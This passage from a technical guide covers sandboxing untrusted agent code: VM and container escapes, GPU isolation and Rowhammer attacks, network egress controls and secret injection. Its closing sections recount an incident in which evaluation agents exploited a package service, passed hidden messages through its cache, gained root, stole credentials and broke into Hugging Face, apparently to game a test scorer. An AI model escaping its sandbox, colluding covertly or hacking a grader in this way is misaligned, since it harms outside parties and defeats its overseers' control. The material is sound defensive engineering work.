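Flushing helps when programs take turns on a core, but it does less against a tenant running on the core at the same time. Many processors support simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs run on one core at once and share its caches and internal buffers. An operator can turn the feature off or use core scheduling, which lets only programs that trust each other share a core. Agache and colleagues recommend turning multithreading off on Firecracker hosts. When Intel introduced its version in 2002, its engineers measured gains of up to 30% on server benchmarks, so turning it off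 would have reduced throughput on those tests by up to about 23%. Processors have changed since, so an operator should measure the loss on the actual workload. Core scheduling can reduce throughput less, since one tenant's programs can still share a core.

These defences are incomplete. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues found in 2023 that Firecracker by itself added little protection against such attacks, and that one form of Spectre still worked with the recommended defences on and multithreading off. Researchers writing recently in the hacker magazine Phrack claim to have seen data leak from a host to a guest through a previously undocumented processor buffer. However, the agent in the Trail of Bits test tried to read memory with Spectre, found it unreliable and went back to software bugs. As long as software flaws are this easy to find, they are the more pressing problem for most operators.

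### Whether virtual machines still isolate better than containers

ITScape, Januscape, Zapscape and PwnEscape were all flaws in host kernel code that does complicated work for a guest. None of them required a failure of the processor's separation between guest and host. A smaller VMM would not have prevented them, since even Firecracker relies on KVM and on Linux's network code. All four flaws existed for years before anyone reported them, from about two years for ITScape to 18 for PwnEscape.

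Moving a program from an ordinary container into a virtual machine removes most of the system calls it could make directly to the host kernel, but it also adds new host code that the program can reach. In an ordinary container, the program has no emulated interrupt controller to attack, and Docker does not give it access to KVM.

Replacing containers with virtual machines is still worthwhile. Operators who relied on containers faced at least six Linux flaws that could give an attacker root access within about two months of 2026, and attackers reportedly used one of them, Copy Fail, almost at once. The four virtual machine escapes came over roughly five months, two of them depended on a feature that an operator can turn off, and the published accounts report no attacks on real systems. *Dirty Frag*, written by ShivamNayak11 for a company that sells Firecracker sandboxes, reports that the exploit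 did not get past the microVM, even with a deliberately unpatched kernel. The company has an interest in that result, but one would expect it because the guest has its own page cache.

Larger vulnerability counts are less useful here. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year as an argument against containers. Linux's developers assign a vulnerability number to almost any bug fix that might affect security, so most of these are not container or virtual machine escapes. The same kernel also runs beneath the virtual machines, so the count is not an argument against containers alone.

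These cases weaken the belief that virtual machine escapes are too rare to plan for. An operator who runs strangers' code in microVMs must be able to replace the host kernel and restart every host within days, as OVHcloud did. Guest kernels are easier to keep current. If each task gets a fresh microVM, the operator can update the guest image once, and every sandbox started afterward will have the new kernel without a host restart.

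## GPUs: passthrough, partitioning and sharing

The language model behind an agent usually runs on other machines, and the sandbox contacts it over the network, so most sandboxes don't need a GPU. An agent needs one if its task is to train a model or test GPU code. The operator then has to give untrusted code access to a device far more complex than the virtual disks and network cards of an ordinary microVM.

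### Why a GPU is hard to confine

A GPU has its own processors, memory and firmware. A program uses the GPU driver to reserve memory on the card and set up a queue, then puts commands in the queue for the GPU to carry out. The GPU fetches data from the computer's main memory by itself, which is called direct memory access (DMA). The page tables that confine a program on the main processor do not apply to DMA, so a GPU running hostile code could read or change the host kernel's memory unless something else restricts it.

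*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's GPUs divide privilege. The user's GPU code has the least privilege. The kernel driver, which runs on the CPU, allocates the GPU's memory and sets up the page tables that keep each process's data there separate. A small processor on the card runs trusted firmware that starts and manages the GPU. The page tables are stored in the same memory chips as users' data, so damage to those chips can undermine the isolation.

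The driver adds to the attack surface. Programs send it requests through ioctl, a system call that carries device-specific commands. A seccomp filter cannot inspect the details of these requests, a limit that also applies to Linux's older call for creating sockets. Alex Zenla, whose company Edera sells GPU isolation, told LinuxInsider that many GPU drivers are large, closed-source components and that a bug in one can give an attacker access to all of the host kernel's memory. NVIDIA does publish an open-source version of its kernel driver, which Lin and colleagues modified to study the page tables.

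GPU drivers still have serious bugs. A customer's post on NVIDIA's forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, cites a use-after-free bug from NVIDIA's May 2026 bulletin, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. The customer asks whether machines with no outside connection need the patch, since an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. A host that runs agents' code already meets that condition.

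### Sharing the host's driver

Operators usually give a container access to a GPU by installing the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The toolkit adds the GPU's device files and the matching driver libraries to the container as it starts, while the driver stays in the host kernel. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, also exposes the GPU inside a container. According to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to give a sandboxed agent GPU access* (2026), turning on the GPU relaxes none of the sandbox's other controls, such as its limits on files and network connections. However, the host kernel enforces the file limits, and the agent's code can now send requests to a large driver in that kernel, so a bug in the driver could let the code bypass those limits.

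gVisor's user-space kernel, the Sentry, has no GPU driver of its own. As gVisor's *GPU Support* explains, a component called nvproxy forwards a program's ioctl requests to the host's NVIDIA driver. It passes on only the requests it recognises, and only for driver versions that gVisor's developers have added, so a program cannot reach the driver's more obscure commands. But a permitted request still reaches the host driver with arguments that the program largely chose, whereas for ordinary system calls the Sentry composes its own requests.

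gVisor's developers did not intend nvproxy to separate GPU users from one another. Their design proposal, *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), lists isolation beyond what the driver and hardware provide as a non-goal.

Several containers can share one GPU by taking turns, which is called time-slicing. The driver gives each process its own address space on the card and switches between processes, but data from all of them can stay in the card's memory between turns. Time-slicing does not limit how much of that memory one container takes. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets programs from different containers run on the card at the same time.

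Faults can spread between tenants who share a card this way. On NVIDIA's Ampere-generation workstation cards, an uncorrectable memory error stops every program on the GPU and leaves the card unusable until it is reset.

### Hardware partitions and virtual GPUs

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a card in hardware. According to *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), a paper on attacks on multi-GPU machines, each partition gets its own ports on the chip's internal network, L2 cache banks, memory controllers and memory address buses. One tenant therefore cannot push another's data out of the cache or use up its memory bandwidth. NVIDIA introduced MIG with Ampere, mainly for server GPUs, and an administrator has to set it up. The A100, an Ampere server GPU, supports up to seven partitions.

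MIG partitions the GPU, but containers with separate partitions still send their requests to the same driver in the host kernel. An attacker who exploits that driver can reach every partition.

With virtual GPUs, each tenant has a virtual machine whose guest kernel runs the NVIDIA driver. NVIDIA's software on the host gives each virtual GPU a fixed amount of the card's memory. The virtual GPUs either take turns on the card's processors or use separate MIG partitions. Some server GPUs can also appear to the host as several devices, called virtual functions, which the host assigns to different virtual machines. The documentation of HYPR, a tool for running virtual machines, gives the A100 and the H100 as examples.

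A bug in the guest's driver exposes only that guest. However, NVIDIA's host software handles requests from every guest, so it replaces the driver as part of the attack surface.

NVIDIA does not support virtual GPUs on Arm machines, according to *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026). These machines include its Grace Hopper GH200, which combines an Arm processor and a GPU in one module. The strongest separation for tenants who share a GH200's GPU is therefore a MIG partition in a container, and the tenants still share a driver.

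### Passthrough, step by step

Passthrough gives one virtual machine direct control of a whole GPU and removes the GPU driver from the host's attack surface. On Linux, operators do this with VFIO, a framework that gives ordinary programs direct access to devices "in a secure, IOMMU protected environment", according to the Linux kernel documentation (*VFIO*). The IOMMU is hardware that limits which memory a device can read or write. It does this by translating the device's addresses through page tables that the host controls, much as KVM's tables do for a guest's own memory accesses.

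1. The administrator detaches the GPU from its ordinary driver, so host programs can no longer use it.
2. The administrator binds the GPU to VFIO's stand-in driver. This driver lets a VMM open the device but cannot do any graphics or computing work with it.
3. The VMM asks VFIO to enter the guest's memory in the IOMMU's tables. If KVM maps the guest's page 12 to page 90,412 of the host's memory, the IOMMU now does the same for the GPU. It blocks any transfer to an address outside the guest. Similar hardware restricts the interrupts that the GPU may send.
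4. The guest starts and loads the GPU driver. The VMM has mapped the card's control registers into the guest, so the driver can use most of them directly, without a VM exit.
5. When the guest shuts down, the host resets the GPU before the next tenant gets it. The reset has to stop any remaining work and clear the card's settings, and the operator must also make sure that something clears the card's memory.

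The guest may run a modified driver and send the card any command. The host relies on the IOMMU to contain the consequences, so an operator has to confirm that it is on and enforcing its tables.

Kata Containers cannot use Firecracker for GPU passthrough, so operators need QEMU or Cloud Hypervisor. Edera uses its own hypervisor, partly to keep QEMU out of the path to the GPU.

### IOMMU groups and traffic between devices

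The IOMMU can check only traffic that reaches it. A server often has several devices behind one PCI Express switch, which may send data directly from one device to another. A GPU under a guest's control could then write to a storage controller on the same switch without the IOMMU checking the transfer.

A PCI Express feature called Access Control Services makes a switch send traffic between devices up to the IOMMU first. Linux checks for this feature and puts devices that it cannot isolate from each other in the same IOMMU group. VFIO works with whole groups, so if the GPU shares a group with the host's network card, the host cannot use the network card while a guest has the GPU. The administrator has to give up both devices or move one to another slot. A GPU's built-in sound device is often in the same group, but it can go to the guest along with the GPU.

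Some administrators use an unofficial kernel patch that makes Linux split such groups anyway. The patch changes only how Linux lists the devices. The switch can still pass traffic between them, so the patch is unsafe when the guest may be hostile.

Many large servers also connect their GPUs to each other with NVLink, a fast link that bypasses both the PCI Express switches and the IOMMU. *Spy in the GPU-box* describes how a program on one GPU can learn about another GPU's activity over these links. The safest arrangement is to give all GPUs joined by NVLink to the same tenant, or to divide the links so that none connects different tenants' GPUs.

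### Flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

Like runc, the toolkit handles untrusted containers with high privileges on the host, and it has had similar flaws.

CVE-2024-0132 was a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-0132*, a specially made container image could gain access to the host's file system if the toolkit had its default settings. The flaw did not affect containers that received their GPU through the Container Device Interface, a newer standard for describing devices to container software. Version 1.16.2 of the toolkit fixed it. According to CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024), NVIDIA also had to update its GPU Operator, which manages GPU software on Kubernetes.

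In May 2025, the security firm Wiz reported CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, one of the toolkit's helper programs ran with full privileges on the host while a container was starting, but inherited settings from the container's image. An attacker who got the operator to run a malicious image could use those settings to make the helper load the attacker's code and gain root on the host. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) classifies the flaw as an untrusted search path and rates its severity 9.0 out of 10. Version 1.17.8 fixed the flaw, and operators who could not update could turn off the helper.

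Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes a third flaw, another time-of-check to time-of-use error, which affects the NVIDIA Container Toolkit up to version 1.19.0 and is fixed in 1.19.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260 NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2026) dates the report to 1 July 2026.

Time-slicing and MIG do not protect against such flaws when the toolkit sets up the tenants' containers. gVisor may not help either, because the Sentry does not protect the container's setup. If the container runs inside a virtual machine with a passed-through GPU, the toolkit also runs in the guest, so an attacker who exploits it gains root only there. Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization, between tenants that share hardware. Three escapes in three years support this advice, although Wiz sells a tool for finding vulnerable installations.

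Operators can avoid much of this risk by building every image themselves and letting agents only run commands inside it, because an agent that can build and start its own images has the access needed for an attack.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges arranged in rows. A program that rapidly and repeatedly accesses one row can drain charge from a neighbouring row until some of its bits change. This effect, called Rowhammer, has been publicly known in ordinary computer memory since 2014.

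*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to produce Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card. The attack flipped eight bits across four memory banks of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. A single flip in a model's weights was enough to reduce the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. The attack worked only if the attacker's and victim's data shared the card's memory, as they can under time-slicing, and the card's error correction was off.

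In 2026, researchers went from spoiling other tenants' results to taking over the host. GPUBreach flips a bit in the attacker's own GPU page table. The attacker can then rewrite that table and reach anything in the card's memory, including other processes' encryption keys and model weights. To reach the host, Lin, Yan and colleagues corrupted data that the host's driver trusts and the GPU is allowed to write. The IOMMU permits those writes because the driver needs them. The corrupted data made the driver write to the wrong places in kernel memory, which gave the researchers root access even with the IOMMU on. Google paid them $600 for the report, far less than it paid for Januscape.

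Two other attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, gave control of the host's memory only if the IOMMU was off. Schneier notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings.

NVIDIA's main advice was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC). On these cards, ECC is thought to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one wrong bit in each 16-byte block and detect two, but three can go undetected. ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows programs by up to 10%. GPUBreach reports that two cloud companies left it off by default.

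*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then defeated ECC by causing far more bit flips. With ECC off, the attack caused 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Ampere workstation cards, compared with about 16 for GPUHammer. At that density, several wrong bits sometimes fall in the same block. With ECC on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error on the A6000 about once an hour, and each error left the card unusable until a reset or reboot.

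They also became root on the host with ECC on, in two ways. One used a triple error that ECC did not detect, and it worked even with the IOMMU on. The other used double errors, which the GPU detects, but it takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the program, long enough for the attack to take over a host whose IOMMU was off. Preparing the attack took four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. A sandbox that lasts a few minutes makes the preparation harder, but an attacker who kept getting the same card might spread it over many sessions.

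NVIDIA issued a notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for researchers, summarises the advice: operators should use ECC and the IOMMU together, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and choose data-centre cards where security matters most. A driver update alone does not fix the problem. NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit takeover of the host, but GPUThor's triple-error attack shows that operators should not count on it to block every version.

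The risk from these attacks depends on the card and its configuration. GPUThor produced no bit flips on the tested GPUs with HBM (the stacked memory in most large server GPUs) or GDDR6X, or on the newer tested models with GDDR6. MIG users therefore appear safer for now, but mainly because of the memory in their cards. Giving a container sole use of a vulnerable card does not remove the risk, because the attack can target the host's driver. Under passthrough, the driver runs in the guest and the IOMMU confines the GPU to the guest's memory, so the published attacks on the driver should give an attacker control of only the guest.

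### What one tenant leaves for the next

Some GPUs have leaked one user's data to another. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes CVE-2023-4969, a flaw in which some GPUs did not clear local memory between programs. Local memory is the small, fast working space that GPU programs use for intermediate results. In the researchers' test, one program filled this memory with recognisable values, and a second program found them by repeatedly reading the memory without writing to it first. With the same method, an attacker on a shared GPU could reconstruct a language model's answers to another user.

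The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The researchers did not find it on NVIDIA GPUs, but earlier work had found leaks between processes on those, even in virtualized environments. The driver or firmware can prevent the leak by clearing the memory before another program can use it. The risk is greatest when tenants take turns on a card. Under passthrough, it arises only if the card's memory isn't cleared before the next tenant gets the card.

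After an uncorrectable memory error, an NVIDIA GPU replaces the affected row with a spare at the next reset, and later resets do not undo the replacement. According to the GPUThor paper, the card qualifies as defective after nine such errors in one bank or 512 across the whole card. At the hourly rate measured on the A6000, reaching 512 errors would take about three weeks. A tenant could therefore wear out a rented card, and the damage would remain for the owner and later users.

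Firmware stored on the card also survives a reset. An operator who gives tenants whole GPUs should check that the firmware is unchanged before reassigning a card, since a guest with passthrough has had direct access to the hardware.

### Side channels between partitions

MIG does not divide every part of a GPU. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, cites research showing that MIG partitions shared a cache of recent address translations. Programs in different partitions could use this cache as a covert channel, a hidden way to pass messages.

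PAGE404 exploits a similar oversight in the GH200, whose GPU can use the main processor's memory directly. Hardware counters track how often the GPU accesses each region of that memory. After a set number of accesses, 256 by default, the driver moves data from the region to the GPU's own memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that all MIG partitions share one limited pool of counters. A program in one partition can use up the counters and so prevent a move in another partition, where a second program can detect the difference by timing its own memory accesses. The researchers sent about 8,500 bits per second this way, with a 1.5% error rate.

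They also found a leak in the driver. The driver handles these moves for all tenants, so the delays reveal what else it is doing. From the delays, a spy program with no special privileges identified which language model a neighbour was running with around 90% accuracy or better. It also estimated the length of the text the model was processing to within about five tokens (words or parts of words) on average.

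NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak was coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack does not need a shared NVLink connection. NVIDIA is right that the spying was coarse, since it revealed what kind of work a neighbour was doing but not the text itself. The covert channel could matter more for agents. If an operator cuts off a sandbox's network to stop hostile code from sending out a key, the code could still signal the key to an accomplice in another partition. At 8,500 bits per second, a 256-bit key takes about 0.03 seconds. Giving each tenant a separate GPU avoids the counters that make this possible.

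### Confidential computing protects the guest

Cloud customers who send valuable models or private data to rented GPUs may not trust the company that owns the machines, a problem that confidential computing addresses. Intel's TDX feature encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host never has. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to a passed-through GPU by encrypting the commands and data sent between the processor and the card, and the traffic between GPUs. Before sending any secrets, the customer can check which software has started by examining a signed report from the hardware, a process called attestation.

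Confidential mode stops the host from reading the guest, even if the host is compromised, but it does not stop hostile code in the guest from attacking the VMM, KVM or the host's network code. To protect the host from an agent's code, an operator still needs all the defences in the previous sections. Confidential mode can make the operator's job harder, because monitoring software on the host can no longer inspect the guest's memory. It makes sense for agents that handle data the cloud company must not see.

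In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work in an ordinary virtual machine and in a confidential one, on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The figures therefore measure the slowdown from confidential mode, not from passthrough itself. Running a large language model was about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and 3% slower on eight. Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower because the GPUs exchange a lot of data, which they have to encrypt. Running a model could be 30% to 40% slower with poorly suited software settings.

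Most of that penalty comes from sending work to the GPU in many small pieces. Each submission took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. One test program imitated a single step of a language model, using about 181 submissions. The step took 2.6 milliseconds normally and 6.4 in confidential mode. When the program recorded the whole step and submitted it as a single unit, it took 2.5 milliseconds normally and 2.6 in confidential mode. An agent's experimental code will often submit its work piece by piece, so operators should not expect the 1% to 3% figure to apply to it. Asad and Grunseid's company, Confidential.ai, has an interest in reporting a low penalty, but they also published the high measurements.

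They also rebooted the machine before each measurement, because after some runs a GPU in confidential mode showed full utilization while working more slowly than usual. One early measurement put the overhead at 16% for a task whose real figure was 2%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites work on an older generation of hardware that also found data transfer between the processor and the GPU to be an important source of overhead.

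### What isolation costs on a GPU

Passthrough should reduce speed only slightly, because the guest's driver controls the card directly and the GPU does most of its work without involving the host. LinuxInsider describes the performance as near-native, and Edera claims almost no overhead for its own system, but neither gives measurements. Idle hardware is a bigger drawback, since one tenant keeps the whole GPU even when its agent is only editing text. The host also has to keep all the guest's memory in place while the GPU might access it, so it cannot reallocate unused memory to other sandboxes.

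MIG reduces that waste by letting several tenants use a card, but a tenant cannot borrow a neighbour's idle partition. Partitioning also leaves some capacity unused. Seven MIG partitions use 98 of an A100's 108 processing units, and on the 40-gigabyte version of the card, seven of the smallest partitions provide 35 gigabytes of memory. Time-slicing can use the whole card, but it provides the weakest separation between tenants and makes waits unpredictable.

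| Configuration | Where the GPU driver runs | What separates tenants | What tenants share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU in a container | Host kernel | Container restrictions and the driver | Host kernel and driver | No virtualization overhead; ECC takes 6.25% of memory and up to 10% of speed on the GDDR6 cards studied |
| GPU under gVisor | Host kernel, behind nvproxy | The Sentry for ordinary calls; the driver and hardware for GPU work | Host driver | Works only with supported driver versions and requests |
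| Time-slicing between containers | Host kernel | GPU page tables | Driver, card memory and caches | Waiting for turns; no limit on a neighbour's memory use |
| MIG partitions in containers | Host kernel | Separate cache banks and memory controllers | Driver and some hardware, such as the GH200's counters | About 9% of an A100's processing units unused; idle partitions |
| Virtual GPUs | Each guest, with NVIDIA's manager on the host | Virtual machines and fixed shares of card memory | Manager and card | Fixed memory shares; waiting for turns unless each has a MIG partition |
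| Whole-device passthrough | Guest | Virtual machine and IOMMU | No GPU at the same time; later tenants reuse the card | A whole GPU per tenant; guest memory stays reserved |
| Passthrough with confidential mode | Guest | As for passthrough, with added protection of the guest from the host | As for passthrough | 1–3% for running models, 10–13% for training, 30–40% with poor settings |

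## Network access, credentials and shared services

Few agents can work without network access. A coding agent downloads packages, reads documentation and sends its changes to a code repository, and any program in the sandbox can use the same connections. Hostile code can misuse these connections without escaping the sandbox, and so can a model that goes too far in pursuing its task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, after reaching the internet through a service that OpenAI had provided for installing packages.

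### Deciding where traffic may go

The safest choice is to give the sandbox no network access. A container can start with an empty network namespace, and a microVM can start without a virtual network card. Leaving out the card also keeps the guest from reaching the host code involved in PwnEscape. The agent's software still sends commands and receives output through its own channel, and it contacts the language model from outside the sandbox. The operator must add every package the task needs to the image beforehand. Secrets can still leave the sandbox in the results. If the npm install script copies a key into a project file and the developer later publishes the project, the key becomes public.

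An operator who must allow some traffic can set the host's firewall to drop every packet except those to listed addresses. The firewall must be outside the sandbox, because code with root in a virtual machine can rewrite the guest's own firewall rules. Address lists are simple but work poorly for websites. Large services change their addresses often, and a content delivery network serves many unrelated sites from the same addresses, so one entry can allow traffic to sites the operator never considered.

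A list of names, such as registry.npmjs.org, is easier to maintain. To enforce it, operators usually allow outside connections only through a proxy, a server that makes them on a program's behalf. The program sends the proxy a site's name, and the proxy connects only if that name is on the list. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can read the name but not the request. On some content delivery networks, a program can give the proxy a permitted name and then request a different site inside the encrypted connection.

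Name lookups need a limit too. The domain name system (DNS) translates names into addresses, and a lookup for an uncached name normally reaches a server that the name's owner controls. Code can therefore leak data by looking up names that contain it, even if the firewall blocks everything else. A sandbox behind a proxy often needs no DNS, because the proxy does the lookups. Otherwise, the operator's DNS server should refuse names not on the allowlist.

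An inspecting proxy decrypts the sandbox's traffic. The operator installs a certificate in the sandbox so that programs accept the proxy in place of the real site. The proxy reads each request and forwards the ones it allows over a second encrypted connection. It can allow downloads but refuse uploads, or allow access to only one GitHub repository. Some programs accept only a particular site's certificate, so they stop working when the proxy presents its own. The proxy also adds to the attack surface because it has to process hostile input while it holds decrypted traffic.

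OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a central web cache that let some of the company's research sandboxes fetch internet content but did not restrict them to downloads. On 26 May 2026, agents used the cache to reach Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. They found six access tokens that users had left exposed, created a repository and set up a small relay on Hugging Face's servers, through which they ran a Google search. A download-only cache would have refused the requests that created the repository and the relay, but a download request can still carry some data out in its address.

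Some dangerous destinations are local. A rented cloud machine can get its settings and temporary keys to the cloud account from its provider's metadata service, which has a fixed local address. A container on that machine may also be able to reach the service, so an agent's code could obtain whatever access the operator gave the machine. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents running code on its servers collected temporary keys from this kind of service. Operators should block the metadata address on the host and give the machine few permissions in case the block fails. Amazon's newer version of the service requires a session token and can limit its replies to one network hop, which stops them from reaching most containers that have their own network namespace.

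### Package mirrors

A package mirror keeps copies of public packages on the operator's network. The sandbox then needs only one destination for installs, and the operator can delay new releases until others have had time to find malware in them. This would reduce the risk from the npm install script, although a mirror will still distribute a malicious package that nobody has noticed.

Some mirrors are caching proxies, which fetch a package from the public registry the first time a sandbox requests it. An agent can install almost anything without waiting for approval, but the sandbox has a live path to the internet through the proxy, which is a large piece of software. Alternatively, a separate job can copy approved packages to a server that has no internet connection. This takes more work, and an agent has to wait if it needs a package that hasn't been copied, but an attacker who takes over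 the server gains no direct route to the internet.

### Keeping keys out of the sandbox

The easiest way to give an agent access to a service is to put a key in a file or an environment variable. Every program running as the same user can usually read it there, including the install script. With secret injection, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the key and adds it to requests. Suppose the agent wants to send a change to the company's code repository:

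1. The agent's program sends the request to the proxy with a placeholder where the key would go.
2. The proxy identifies the sandbox from its network connection and checks that this sandbox may perform this action on this repository.
3. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request to the repository over an encrypted connection.
4. The proxy removes any copy of the key from the reply and returns the rest to the sandbox.

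If the key is never in the sandbox, hostile code there cannot steal it. The code can still misuse the key through the proxy while the sandbox is running, for example by sending malicious code to the repository, so the check in step 2 is as important as hiding the key. The proxy must also tie each key to one destination, or the code could make the proxy send the key to an attacker's server. The proxy needs to check replies too, because some web services return a copy of the request they received, which can include the key. OpenAI says that its agents have captured credentials this way.

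Injection does not work for programs that use the key to sign each request instead of sending it. For these, the proxy has to produce the signature itself. If the operator must put a key in the sandbox, it should be a new key for that run, give access only to what the task needs, and expire soon after the task is expected to end. With a separate key for each run, the operator can also see which run did what and cancel one key without stopping the other runs.

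These measures protect only the operator's own keys. An agent with access to the web can also find keys that strangers have published by mistake, as OpenAI's agents did repeatedly.

### How OpenAI's agents reached the internet

OpenAI's research platform started a separate container for each run, inside a virtual machine. One of the tests it ran was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working exploit. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that block dangerous requests to measure the models' full ability. The containers in these tests had no direct internet access. They installed packages through JFrog's Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted itself and that could fetch material from the internet. Many of the sandboxes logged in to it with the same credential.

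In May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Agents in separate runs found such notes and added their own. The shared credential gave them enough access to do this without exploiting a vulnerability. By 26 May, they had found a server-side request forgery flaw, which let them make the package service fetch internet addresses for them. On 26 June, agents used a second flaw to exchange the shared credential for an administrator's. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) identifies this flaw as CVE-2026-65616 and explains that the service renewed credentials without checking their signatures.

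The agents used the package service so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. OpenAI's engineers took it offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the vulnerable functions. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet through it again by exploiting another unknown flaw.

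On 9 July, an agent working on ExploitGym gained root in the virtual machine that contained its sandbox, and that night a second agent did the same. OpenAI's report does not explain how. The second agent tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. It then exploited the package service and reached the internet through that service's own connection, which the controls allowed. Root in the virtual machine was probably not necessary for this, since other agents had reached the internet the day before.

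Once outside, the agents found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running a publicly accessible program there without a login, and the agents took it over and used it as a base. Modal says that its isolation held. The agents did not need to break it, because the customer's container had the internet access they wanted. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 workers of Hugging Face's dataset service, gained root on at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

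OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

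After the rebuild, the agents wrote their messages as directory names in the package service's cache. According to Wijk and colleagues, they needed only the permissions for installing packages. Removing the shared credential therefore did not separate the runs. Sandboxes can communicate through a shared service if one can change something in it that another can see. An operator who needs to keep runs apart should give each one its own copy of the service, or use a mirror that sandbox requests cannot change.

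The agents had a reason to look for a way to pass tasks without solving them. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. OpenAI says the agents looked for the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that agents could trick it into marking impossible tasks as passed.

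### Missed warnings

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and found several cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. On-call staff nevertheless advised that the test could continue.

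A third warning came on 5 July, when responders to the outage found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that someone had taken over the package service as an administrator. They repaired the service, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later.

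In those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. They also used a recently published Linux kernel flaw to escape one of the package service's containers and gain root access to its host machine. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two cases. It made the incident public on 21 July.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which examines agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is weak evidence that the monitoring would detect a new attack, because an attack is easier to detect when its course is already known. The June alert also shows that detection is of little use if nobody stops the run.

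### A permitted service lends the sandbox its reach

GitLab's security team argues that an allowlist gives the sandbox "the reach of any destination it can take over". A package service, for example, is a complex program with vulnerabilities of its own. OpenAI's package service could connect to the internet, so any agent that could exploit it could do the same. Operators usually judge an allowlist entry by what data could leave through it, which makes a package service look harmless because an installer mostly downloads files.

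GitLab recommends that the operator of a package service block functions an installer never needs, such as administration and credential renewal, allow the service to connect only to the registries it serves, and monitor it for unusual traffic. GitLab also recommends that any internal service untrusted code can reach be protected as though it were on the public internet.

The limit on outgoing connections would probably have helped OpenAI most, because it does not depend on knowing about a flaw in advance. An agent that made the service fetch an address could have reached only the registries. Even an agent running its own code on the service, as some did on 13 July, would have had to get past a firewall outside the service. OpenAI's repairs in early July mostly closed routes that the agents had already used, and the agents soon found another.

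The same reasoning applies to every other service that a sandbox can contact, including DNS servers, log collectors and inspecting proxies. A proxy that injects secrets is an especially attractive target because an attacker who takes it over gets every secret it holds. It should hold secrets for as few sandboxes as practical and do little besides check and forward requests.

### A capable model or a badly built sandbox

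Security engineer Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the incident was an operational failure by OpenAI. He describes the familiar mistake of letting isolated programs share a component that has network access. Browser makers assume that an attacker will eventually break their sandbox, and build further defences to limit the damage. In his view, OpenAI did not make that assumption, even though it was testing a model trained to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

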